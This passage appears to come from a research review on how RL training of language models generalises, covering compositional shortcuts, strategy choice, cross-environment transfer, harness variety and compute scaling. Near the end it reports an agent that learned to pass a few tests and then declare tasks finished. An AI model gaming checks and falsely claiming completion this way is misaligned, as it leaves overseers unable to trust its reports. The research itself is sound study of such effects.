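A model's pretraining on a large part of the internet may have included many examples of nested functions, so RL might only have revived a strategy the model had already learned. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small network from scratch on an invented language of 20 symbols. Each symbol can expand into certain longer strings, which can contract back into that symbol. For example, if b can expand into dff, then dff can contract into b. They pretrained the network on random chains of steps, each a single expansion or contraction.

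In the RL task, the network received a long string and had to reduce it to one symbol. The reward depended only on the final symbol and the format, so a response with an invalid step could still earn reward. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens. The shortest solution using single steps fitted within this limit on problems of difficulty 1 but not on harder ones, so the network needed a shortcut for those.

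Of the 16 problems at each difficulty level, the pretrained network solved only three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL on only the first three levels, it solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

The researchers could check every step against the rules of the language. At first, most steps in successful solutions made a single contraction. Around training iteration 5,000, the network began to merge successive contractions into one step. For instance, if ae contracts into c and bc into a, it learned to turn bae directly into a. By about iteration 12,500, merged steps outnumbered single ones. By the end of training, most merged steps were no longer lucky guesses but reused rules the network had already discovered.

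Rejection fine-tuning improved the network faster at first but then levelled off. It also produced plenty of shortcuts, but most of them were invalid. The difference comes from how the two methods treat failures. Suppose that n of the G rollouts for a problem succeed, and that some feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO makes the feature more common if

$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}>0$$

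For example, if an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of 4 successful rollouts and 9 of 12 failed ones, GRPO discourages it because it is less common among the successes (0.5) than the failures (0.75). Rejection fine-tuning uses only the successes, so it trains the model to imitate the shortcut in half of its examples.

The team tested a pretrained language model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logic circuits. They first fine-tuned it to remove one gate at a time, using invented names for the gates, then used RL to reward correct final answers within 128 tokens. Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits small enough to fit this limit, but rarely solved larger ones even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 larger circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. All these solutions used a valid shortcut that removed several gates at once.

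The table lists the shortcuts the researchers examined. X and Y stand for any part of a circuit, and ⊕ means "one or the other but not both".

| Shortcut | Required during RL | Correct uses on new circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variables had different names in every problem, so the model had learned operations rather than fixed strings. It also extended them to a case it had never needed. That case had the same structure as the others, since in each of the first three shortcuts the part in brackets is always true or always false and can be dropped. The model never used the last shortcut, which relies on a different idea. RL had therefore taught the model something more general than a memorised rule, but much narrower than skill at simplifying logic.

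### What the model must already be able to do

*Select and Improve* reports an experiment that seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. Its problems chained together several calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. RL on chains of three to five calculations improved performance substantially if fine-tuning had included some chains of two. There was no improvement when fine-tuning had covered only the separate calculations, even though the model could do each one.

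Qu offers an explanation based on whether the model, before RL, ever produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step when told to. If it can do the steps but never produces a complete solution, there is nothing for RL to reward.

To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One rotates the string to the left, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem required two to four operations, with at least one of each kind. Three small models received different amounts of supervised training and then identical RL. The table gives the percentage of new problems each model solved on a single attempt before and after RL. The figures after RL are averages over three runs.

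| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

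All three models in the third row carried out each operation almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned to combine them, perhaps because it could already solve a few of the training problems. According to its training logs, before RL it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, even though it had solved none of the test problems. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts, which was apparently enough for RL to build on. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the starting model already solved about 5% of three-function chains, which may be why RL worked there and not in *Select and Improve*.

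The models in the second row had seen the digit-changing operation only inside combined problems. After the 300 examples, they sometimes used it correctly in those problems but almost always failed when asked to do it alone, so the skill they had learned depended on the surrounding problem. Results like this make it hard to measure what a model can do before RL. Qu concedes that the experiments do not show that testing individual steps improves predictions beyond counting complete solutions.

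Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the arrangement of the pretraining data matters too. They pretrained one network on data in which contractions often followed one another, and a second on data with about as many contractions but fewer in succession. RL reliably produced shortcuts only in the first network. The shortcuts developed from sequences that the network already tended to produce, so practice at the individual steps was not enough.

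### Separate skills and combined tasks

RL may never reward a model for combining skills if each training environment requires only one skill at a time. That would weaken the case for generality, which often assumes that adding environments will strengthen whatever they share. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, with one skill per problem. Accuracy on each skill often exceeded 69%, but the gains rarely carried over to problems that needed both. On problems that required a qualitatively new approach, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

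He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared the two kinds of training directly. The tasks used standard data structures, such as arrays and search trees. One version of the model practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, while the other practised sequences of operations and was rewarded only for the correct final state. Both versions trained for the same number of steps on problems of length 5 to 10 and were tested on problems up to length 30.

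Training on single operations improved accuracy on single operations but did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The difference between the two kinds of training was small when a sequence repeated one operation, larger when it mixed insertions and deletions, and largest when the model had to work on separate branches and merge the results. On the branching task, the accuracy of the model trained on single operations quickly fell to almost zero as problems grew longer. The model trained on whole tasks did much better, but its accuracy also dropped sharply with length.

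The comparison slightly favours training on sequences, because a sequence of ten operations gives more practice than one operation. He and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect the difference. Let ε be the model's average error rate on single operations, T the number of steps in a sequence, q(c) the share of single-operation training in which situation c occurs, and μ_t(c) the chance of meeting c at step t if all has gone well so far. The chance of failing the whole sequence is then at most

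$$\varepsilon\cdot\max_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}$$

If a model has a 1% error rate and the steps of a 20-step sequence resemble its single-operation training, its chance of failing the sequence is at most 20%. But ten of the steps might involve a situation that made up only 5% of that training. If all of the model's errors occur in that situation, it fails there 20% of the time, and its chance of getting all ten steps right is about 11%. A model can therefore have a high average score on separate skills and still fail most tasks that combine them.

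The strategies learned from sequences also had limits. The model still beat its base version when the researchers changed the shape of the search trees or the density of the graphs. It had learned to sequence operations it knew, but it gained little on tasks that needed an operation missing from training, such as dividing points in a plane along a chosen axis. Training directly on those tasks brought much larger gains. The model also improved only modestly when the researchers presented the same kinds of problem as stories about booking medical appointments or travelling between planets.

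### Dropping a strategy on harder problems

In the composition experiments, the model had only one practical way to solve most problems. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, by Ziqi Pang and Yu-Xiong Wang, presents a more demanding test, in which the model can choose between a strategy that works on harder problems and one that doesn't. The test uses the inversion task described earlier, in which the model is given a piece of code and an output and must find digit strings that the code turns into that output.

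They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 functions and kept 6 others for testing. All 24 give the same output for several different inputs. One of them outputs the difference between neighbouring digits, for example, so 20, 31 and 42 all give 22. Each training problem had an output of four to six digits and asked for two different solutions. The researchers then made the test problems harder in four ways:

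- asking for three to six solutions
- using outputs of six to ten digits
- doing both at once
- using new functions whose input and output differ in length

A language-model judge labelled each response as derivation if the tested model worked out most of the digits from equations, or as enumeration if it guessed whole strings and checked them. The judge's labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 responses.

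The model scored about 91% on the six new functions when the outputs and requests were like those in training, and it used derivation in 85% of its responses. It still scored above 80% when it had to find more solutions. On the other three tests, it used derivation less than half the time. Accuracy fell to 6% when the functions changed the length of the string. In most failures, the model kept trying one candidate after another until it reached the token limit.

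The model had clearly learned derivation and could apply it to functions it had never seen, but it had not learned to use it on every problem of this type. No one could have detected this from training scores, because "derive the answer" and "derive the answer when the problem looks familiar" lead to the same behaviour on familiar problems. The result fits the theory of Cheng and colleagues, in which how often a model uses a strategy on a new problem depends on how closely that problem resembles the ones where the strategy earned reward.

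### How problems with one answer restored derivation

Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with inversions that have exactly one answer, such as undoing a function that reverses the string and adds one to each digit. The new problems were not clearly harder, and they were less like the test problems, which all asked for several answers. Accuracy on the familiar kind of problem barely changed. But on functions that change the length of the string, the share of responses that used derivation rose from 48.3% to 93.3%, and accuracy rose from 5.3% to 21.7%, averaged over three runs of each version.

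This is probably because guessing is rewarded much less often when only one answer is correct. In the example above, 16 of the 100 two-digit strings give the output 22, so a random guess is right 16% of the time. If only one string gave that output, a guess would be right 1% of the time. With five digits, it would be right one time in 100,000.

The paper expresses this in bits of information. If there are $|Y|$ possible answers and $|Y^*|$ correct ones, finding a correct answer takes

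$$D=\log_2\frac{|Y|}{|Y^*|}$$

bits. This is 2.6 bits for the output 22, and 6.6 bits for a two-digit problem with one answer. Deriving one digit of a five-digit answer removes nine tenths of the candidates and gains 3.3 bits. Rejecting one wrong guess out of 100,000 gains about 0.00001 bits. A model with a limited number of tokens therefore needs derivation more as D grows.

It may seem odd that RL could favour the more informative steps, since GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Pang and Wang show that the differences emerge on average. Let p(s) be the model's chance of eventually succeeding from state s, meaning the prompt and everything written so far. Writing the token a_t changes this chance by

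$$\Delta p_t=p(s_{t+1})-p(s_t)$$

These changes add up to the final reward minus the initial chance of success, p₀. With large groups, the expected GRPO update is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Delta p_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

On average, each token thus receives credit for how much it raised the chance of success. A derivation step can raise that chance a lot, while a wrong guess hardly changes it. In small groups, random variation can hide the difference.

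The theory suggests other ways to encourage derivation, and Pang and Wang tried two of them. In one run they cut the token limit from 8,000 to 5,000, and in another they added conditions such as "the first digit cannot be 1, 3, 4 or 7". Both changes increased derivation on the harder tests. However, the theory concerns credit on training problems, so it explains why RL would favour derivation there, but not why a model that already derived 85% of its answers stopped doing so when the problems changed.

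Pang and Wang trained a simple classifier to predict, from the network's internal activity, whether a response would use derivation or enumeration. For the original model, the classifier did significantly better than its baseline at the very start of the reasoning. For the model that had also trained on one-answer problems, it did so only after the model had analysed the function. Pang and Wang suggest that the original model may choose a strategy before considering the problem. That is possible, but the network has already processed the whole prompt, including the code, by the time it starts to write, so an early choice could still depend on the problem.

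Greater variety alone did not have the same effect. When Pang and Wang added more functions with several answers, so that both versions trained on the same number of functions, performance on the harder tests did not improve. This matters for the claim that varied training favours general strategies, because new environments discourage a narrow strategy only if it fails in them, and guessing could still succeed on the added functions. The shortcuts in the symbol language fit this explanation, because the token limit made the old step-by-step method useless on the harder training problems.

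Choosing the better strategy also accounted for only part of the improvement. If all the correct answers on the length-changing functions came from derivation, the original model succeeded in about 11% of its derivations and the other model in about 23%. At the original model's success rate, the other model's more frequent derivations would have raised accuracy from 5.3% to about 10%, not to 21.7%. On this rough estimate, more than two thirds of the gain came from better derivations and the rest from more of them.

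Experiments with different mixtures of training problems support the same conclusion. When trained on three single-answer problems for every problem with several answers, the model used derivation most often, but it was less accurate than when trained on equal numbers of each. On a sample of 128 harder problems, it made mistakes in carrying out the method in 32.8% of its responses, compared with 24.2% for the equal mixture. In one case it set up the right equations, solved the first few, wrote that it would solve the rest similarly, and gave wrong answers. It submitted too few solutions in 11.7% of cases, having had less training on problems with several answers.

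Pang and Wang chose their model because it was neither too weak nor too strong for the task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the familiar kind of problem after RL, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after just 20 updates. They did not test whether a stronger model would also abandon derivation on problems hard enough for it. Their paper also cites other results, including Sun and colleagues' *RL Grokking Recipe* (2026), as evidence that general strategies can carry over to new kinds of task.

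## Transfer to other subjects and unseen task environments

Most of the experiments above changed the length, structure or wording of the problems but kept the same kind of task. If RL favours widely useful strategies, training on one kind of task should also improve performance on others. For example, a model trained on mathematics should get better at programming, and an agent trained on online shopping should get better at household tasks.

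### From one subject to another

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan and colleagues, 2025) and *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025) support the view that RL transfers better than supervised fine-tuning. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites both for the idea that RL disturbs a model's earlier learning less, because it rewards the result of a whole attempt instead of fitting the model to a fixed set of answers. But a comparison of two training methods does not show that RL improves performance in new subjects. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Huan and colleagues' finding as RL preserving more generalisation than fine-tuning, which could be true even if RL made performance in new subjects worse.

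*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer in both directions between subjects with checkable answers and open-ended conversation. The study varied the training prompts and the kind of reward separately. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model trained on human preferences, which was not given the correct answer. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 prompts and the same RL algorithm. The table gives percentage scores on tests of mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and conversation (Arena-Hard, a win rate against a version of GPT-4).

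| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 73.7 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

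Training on conversation improved a model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, although only 4.4% of the conversation prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Mathematics training transferred less completely to conversation, where the model trained on mathematics with an answer check scored 15 points lower than the model trained on conversation.

These gains could mean that RL strengthened a general way of reasoning, or merely that it taught a base model to answer questions properly. Before RL, the model reasoned wrongly on 26.6% of MATH500 problems and gave correct answers in the wrong format on only 1.8%. After RL, it reasoned wrongly on about 20–22%, which is some evidence that its reasoning improved.

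The programming gains look more like a change in how the model answers. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base started at 32.9% on HumanEval, well below the 4-billion-parameter model, and rose to between 85% and 90% after RL. The larger model is unlikely to have been so much worse at programming, so before RL it probably failed to present its answers in a usable form. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose developers had already taught it to follow instructions. Its programming score started at 54.9% and ended between 54.3% and 56.7%, regardless of the prompts and reward. Its conversation score barely changed when the reward came from an answer check, but rose from 26.0% to 31.4% when a reward model scored its mathematics and to 45.9% when a reward model scored its conversation. Much of the transfer to programming thus seems to be a one-time gain that only base models can make.

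### Harder tasks in a familiar environment

An agent that acts over many steps may face different commands and a different presentation of information in a new environment, as well as a new subject. Xi and colleagues studied this with two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and five text-based environments:

- **WebShop:** buying a product that fits a description
- **SearchQA:** answering questions with the help of a search engine
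- **TextCraft:** making items by the rules of the game Minecraft
- **ALFWorld:** household tasks
- **BabyAI:** following instructions in a grid world

They first divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how well the 7B model did before RL. The table shows that model's average scores on the hard tasks.

| Environment | Before RL | After RL on easy tasks | After RL on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
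| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

RL on only easy tasks produced 64% to 94% as much improvement as RL on hard tasks. Easy and hard tasks share the same commands and feedback, which probably explains much of the transfer. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid command, so an agent that learns the valid commands on easy tasks has overcome a large obstacle to the hard ones.

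### Unseen environments

Transfer between environments was much weaker. The next table shows how many points the 7B model gained or lost in each environment after RL in one of them.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
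| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained 50.7 and 3.3. Fifteen of the 7B model's 20 scores in unseen environments rose, so there was some transfer, but it was small compared with the gains in the training environment.

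The largest gain, from SearchQA to WebShop, may have come from a change in how the agent searched. Before RL, it tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search box. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and picked them out of the results. This strategy is useful across search tasks but not for the household tasks in ALFWorld, where the score fell by 9.8 points after the same training.

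The largest loss was on WebShop after training on BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training.

### When RL makes unseen environments harder

Liu and colleagues found losses where Xi and colleagues had mostly found gains. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so they first fine-tuned it on example attempts from every environment except Sokoban. They then ran 150 steps of RL in one environment at a time, with three runs per environment. The table gives success rates in percent and two properties of each training environment.

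| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Characters per state | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | | |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 1,572 | 42.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |

All twelve scores in unseen environments fell, so better transfer here means a smaller loss. The average loss was 6.7 points after training on ALFWorld, 4.7 after WebShop, 3.7 after Sokoban and 2.2 after SciWorld. Sokoban and SciWorld, which did the least harm, combine long descriptions of the current state with long attempts. Liu and colleagues treat these as measures of how much information an agent has to process and how far ahead it has to plan. Realism did not help, since training on Sokoban, an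 abstract puzzle, reduced scores less than training on ALFWorld, a simulated household.

Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Three of the four average attempt lengths are also within two steps of one another. Sokoban may also have done less damage only because the model had learned less from it. To test this, the team extended Sokoban training until the model had gained 68 points on Sokoban, more than the 61 points the ALFWorld-trained model had gained on ALFWorld. The Sokoban-trained model still did better than the ALFWorld-trained model on WebShop (36.9% against 30.5%), but no better on SciWorld (9.7% against 10.0%).

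Stronger evidence comes from an intervention by Liu and colleagues, who added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the state description in about half of the training attempts. They did this in three environments and with two starting models, the second of which had received only 20 steps of RL on WebShop instead of the fine-tuning. Success in unseen environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons and fell in three. An agent that has to pick out the relevant facts presumably relies less on the fixed layout of one environment's messages. Even so, only one of the 15 scores ended above its level before RL.

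The team also trained agents that acted without first reasoning in words. When the second starting model was trained on ALFWorld, its success there reached 77.0% without reasoning and 73.0% with it, while its success on WebShop, which it had not trained on, ended at 0.8% and 15.2%. This is a practical example of two policies that score about equally in training but differ greatly in another environment. Reasoning did not always improve transfer. After training on WebShop, for example, agents did better on Sokoban without it.

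It is unclear why one team saw small gains and the other losses. After RL on ALFWorld, the WebShop score rose by 5.7 points in one study and fell by 7.8 in the other. The teams used different model families, and Cheng and colleagues had already found that the same mathematics training moved Qwen's and Gemma's performance in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues had also trained their models on WebShop just before ALFWorld, so the models had more WebShop skill to lose. Fine-tuning seems to have protected performance on the environments it covered. RL on Sokoban lowered WebShop success by 11% of its earlier level in the fine-tuned model and by 56% in the other. But RL on WebShop or ALFWorld lowered the fine-tuned model's success on Sokoban, which the fine-tuning had left out, while the other model's rose slightly.

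### Four kinds of variety

All of these agents trained in a single environment, but the claim is about training in many. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a position paper by Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), distinguishes adding environments from adding tasks. It defines an environment as a set of rules that determines which actions are available, what they do, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A new task changes only the goal, the constraints or the starting conditions. The paper argues that agents need practice with different rule sets to cope with unfamiliar ones.

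Their definition of a rule set includes the agent's tools and its feedback, but researchers have varied these separately, so we can distinguish four kinds of variety: more tasks, more rule sets, more tool setups and more kinds of reward. Adding tool setups has the clearest experimental support. Adding rule sets has some, while adding tasks of the same kind often helps little. Hardly anyone has tested adding kinds of reward.

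### More tasks

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on either 25,000 or 81,000 real programming problems. Scores levelled off early with both sets, and the extra problems helped little. With the same amount of training, adding 20,000 computer-generated problems to the smaller set gave better results on most programming tests than using all 81,000 real ones. The generated problems differed from the real ones in format and templates, which suggests that the kind of problem mattered more than the number. The generated problems did not improve this model's performance in mathematics, but they did improve that of two other models.

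Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, varied the range of subjects used to train terminal agents, which operate a computer by typing commands. They divided about 3,500 training environments into eight domains, such as debugging, security and data processing, and applied RL to an 8-billion-parameter model on all or some of them. On about 300 held-out tasks from all eight domains, success rose from 32.3% before RL to 53.9% with eight training domains, 55.2% with six, 53.6% with four and 49.2% with two. With this many test tasks, the differences among the eight-, six- and four-domain results could easily be due to chance.

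Training on only debugging and system administration produced nearly four fifths of the improvement. Success on security tasks, which this run left out of training, rose from 21.9% to 46.9%. The slightly lower overall score may not be due to the narrower range of subjects, because the two-domain run also had fewer environments, only about 800.

Yao and colleagues explain this transfer by distinguishing skills from behaviours. A skill is the ability to do a single step, such as running a test program correctly, while a behaviour is a pattern over several steps, such as inspecting the files before changing anything or abandoning an approach that keeps failing. They suggest that earlier training supplies the skills and that RL mostly changes the behaviours that determine when the agent uses those skills.

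In one test, GPT-5.4 recorded which of 60 skills appeared in the agent's attempts at 589 tasks before and after RL. Rare skills mostly stayed rare, and skills that tended to appear together still did, with a correlation of 0.83. Which tasks drew on similar skills changed much more, with a correlation of only 0.27. RL apparently left the agent with much the same skills but changed which tasks it used them on. Some of that change could be ordinary variation between attempts, and comparing two sets of attempts by the same model would show how much.

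The team also tried to predict which attempts had succeeded. A classifier that used 12 features of the agent's behaviour ranked a random success above a random failure 74% of the time after RL, up from 64% before it. One that used the list of skills did so only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, a behaviour can accompany success without causing it. When the researchers rewarded the agent for checking its work before finishing, it checked more often but did not solve more tasks. When they penalised it for repeating similar commands with similar results, it repeated itself less and its scores improved.

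Not repeating a failed command helps in every domain, so it is a good candidate for a widely useful pattern. The result therefore fits the claim that RL favours such patterns, but it gives little support to the premise that this requires many domains. All eight domains used the same terminal and the same way of issuing commands, so the experiment can't show whether the behaviours would persist under different rules.

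### More rule sets

Sancaktar and colleagues varied the task rules while holding the number of problems fixed. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on either 20,000 problems from a function-writing environment or 5,000 from each of four programming environments, including that one. In the function-writing environment, the model writes a function that maps given inputs to given outputs. In the other three, it predicts a function's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or finds an input that makes a test fail.

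The mixture led to clearly better results in mathematics, which neither run had trained on. On programming tests, its Pass@1 was slightly lower but its Pass@10 was higher, and it didn't improve on easy problems at the expense of medium ones, as the single-environment run tended to. This is direct evidence that training on several rule sets can transfer better than training on one. However, one of the added environments may simply have been better practice for mathematics, so the result doesn't establish that variety was the cause. Predicting a program's output, for instance, requires careful step-by-step calculation. A run on 20,000 problems of that kind alone would help separate the two explanations.

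When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in two environments one after the other, the second environment improved transfer in some cases and reduced it in others. Training on WebShop alone had raised the model's TextCraft score by 7.1 points, and adding a second environment increased the gain to between 10 and 16 points. But the model scored only 23.0 on WebShop after training on TextCraft and then BabyAI, compared with 38.3 after TextCraft alone. The order also mattered, since training on BabyAI and then SearchQA led to a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order did.

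### More tool setups

A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. It supplies the instructions, defines the tools, reports their results, manages the record of earlier steps and may impose a working procedure. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) made three versions of each of these five components. The possible combinations give 3⁵ = 243 harnesses for the same tasks.

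They chose 18 for training so that, for any two components, each of the nine possible pairs of versions appeared in exactly two harnesses. They then compared RL with these 18 harnesses to RL with one, using the same tasks and 300 training steps. The table gives success rates on ClawGym-Bench, a set of office-like computer tasks, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO. The tests used Claude Code, a commercial agent program that the team had not designed, and 18 harnesses absent from training.

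| Training | Unseen harnesses | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 18.1 | 33.9 |
| RL with one harness | 37.3 | 39.0 |
| RL with 18 harnesses | 52.8 | 45.4 |

The advantage also appeared on two other benchmarks, with a 30-billion-parameter model and with PPO, although its size varied. Training the larger model on 18 harnesses instead of one barely lowered its score with that one harness, from 59.8% to 59.6%, but raised its score with unseen harnesses from 48.1% to 58.6%. The model trained on one harness had therefore learned something that worked only with that harness, which could not be detected from its score there.

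More harnesses were not always better. Training on all 243 worked less well than training on the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the ones used in the test. The fixed training budget may be part of the reason, since in 300 steps of 16 tasks each, a model uses each harness about 267 times if there are 18 but only about 20 times if there are 243. A random set of 18 reached 47.9% on unseen harnesses, about the same as a set of three that covered every version of every component. This study isolates the effect of variety better than the others discussed here. However, all the harnesses served the same tasks, so the results show that a model can learn to handle a range of interfaces, but not that it learns better ways to solve problems.

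### More kinds of reward

Yin and colleagues came close to testing variety in rewards. They compared two runs in which half of the prompts were mathematics and half conversation. A reward model scored everything in one run, while an answer check scored the mathematics in the other. The run with two kinds of reward reached 81.0% on MATH500, compared with 78.6% for the single-reward run. But a repeat of the single-reward run with a different random seed reached 80.6%, so the difference could easily be chance. On AlpacaEval, a conversation test, the run with two kinds of reward scored 46.5%, while the two single-reward runs scored 54.0% and 52.5%. These results give no sign that a second kind of reward helps, but they are weak evidence about training with dozens.

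The quality of the reward has clearer effects. Yao and colleagues examined TMax, a public collection of about 15,000 terminal environments, and judged that more than 60% had at least one flaw, such as weak tests or tests that did not match the instructions. They removed these, along with tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice. Compared with RL on the full collection, RL on the remaining 3,500 produced about twice as much improvement on one benchmark and 30% more on another. Better rewards may not explain all of the difference, because removing impossible tasks also avoids training that would teach the model nothing.

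In an earlier experiment with a different collection of tasks, the team gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. An agent with narrow initial skills learned to satisfy a few tests and then declare the task finished. Its scores rose on tasks like those in training but fell on the outside benchmarks. An agent with broader initial skills improved on those benchmarks under the same reward. Whether a flawed reward leads to a shortcut or useful learning can therefore depend on what the model can already do.

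### Small models and familiar tests

The models in these experiments had between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and most of the runs were short. Yin and colleagues trained for 60 iterations, whereas DeepSeek trained its model for 10,400 steps. Model size had no consistent effect on transfer within this 2 to 32 billion range. Xi and colleagues' two models improved by almost the same amount in unseen environments. Bai and colleagues found that varied harnesses helped the larger model less than the smaller one with GRPO, but more with PPO. Neither result is strong evidence about models many times larger.

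Pretraining data may cover an environment that is absent from RL. BabyAI, ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld all appeared between 2018 and 2022, before the models that researchers tested on them, so the models' pretraining data may include descriptions of the tasks and even solutions.

The AIME competition offers a partial check because its 2026 problems appeared after Qwen3's release. Yin and colleagues gave the base model and three trained versions 32 attempts at each problem from 2024 to 2026. Their figures imply that the trained models solved 25 to 27 of the 60 older problems at least once, compared with 19 for the base model. On the 30 problems from 2026, the only ones the base model could not have seen, the trained models solved 8 to 11 and the base model solved 11. The trained models still succeeded more often on a single attempt in all three years, so memory of old problems can't explain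 the whole improvement. The counts are small enough for chance to matter, but the 2026 results give no sign that RL let the model solve problems that the base model couldn't.

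## More training compute and better algorithms

Most of the transfer experiments used small models and short runs, but the claim is about large-scale training. More compute could give a general pattern time to spread, since the equations for competing strategies predict that a rare pattern spreads slowly at first. But a longer run also reinforces narrow rules, and once those rules earn full reward, there is no more pressure to learn anything better. It isn't obvious in advance whether extra compute favours general patterns or narrow rules.

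### How reward grows with compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how RL performance grows. (A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the processors that train such models.) In most runs they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the model attempted 1,000 other problems 16 times each. After an initial phase, the average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

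$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

The largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. The curve had a ceiling of 64.5%, a C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a B of 1.7. These values imply that the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000, so doubling the compute added only about 5% of that gain. However, the estimated ceiling depends on the formula used. A power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, although its actual pass rate was levelling off near 65%.

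The ceiling also applies only to a particular model, set of problems and training method. The table shows, in percent, how some changes affected it. Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to two points as within the margin of error.

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 52 | 61 |
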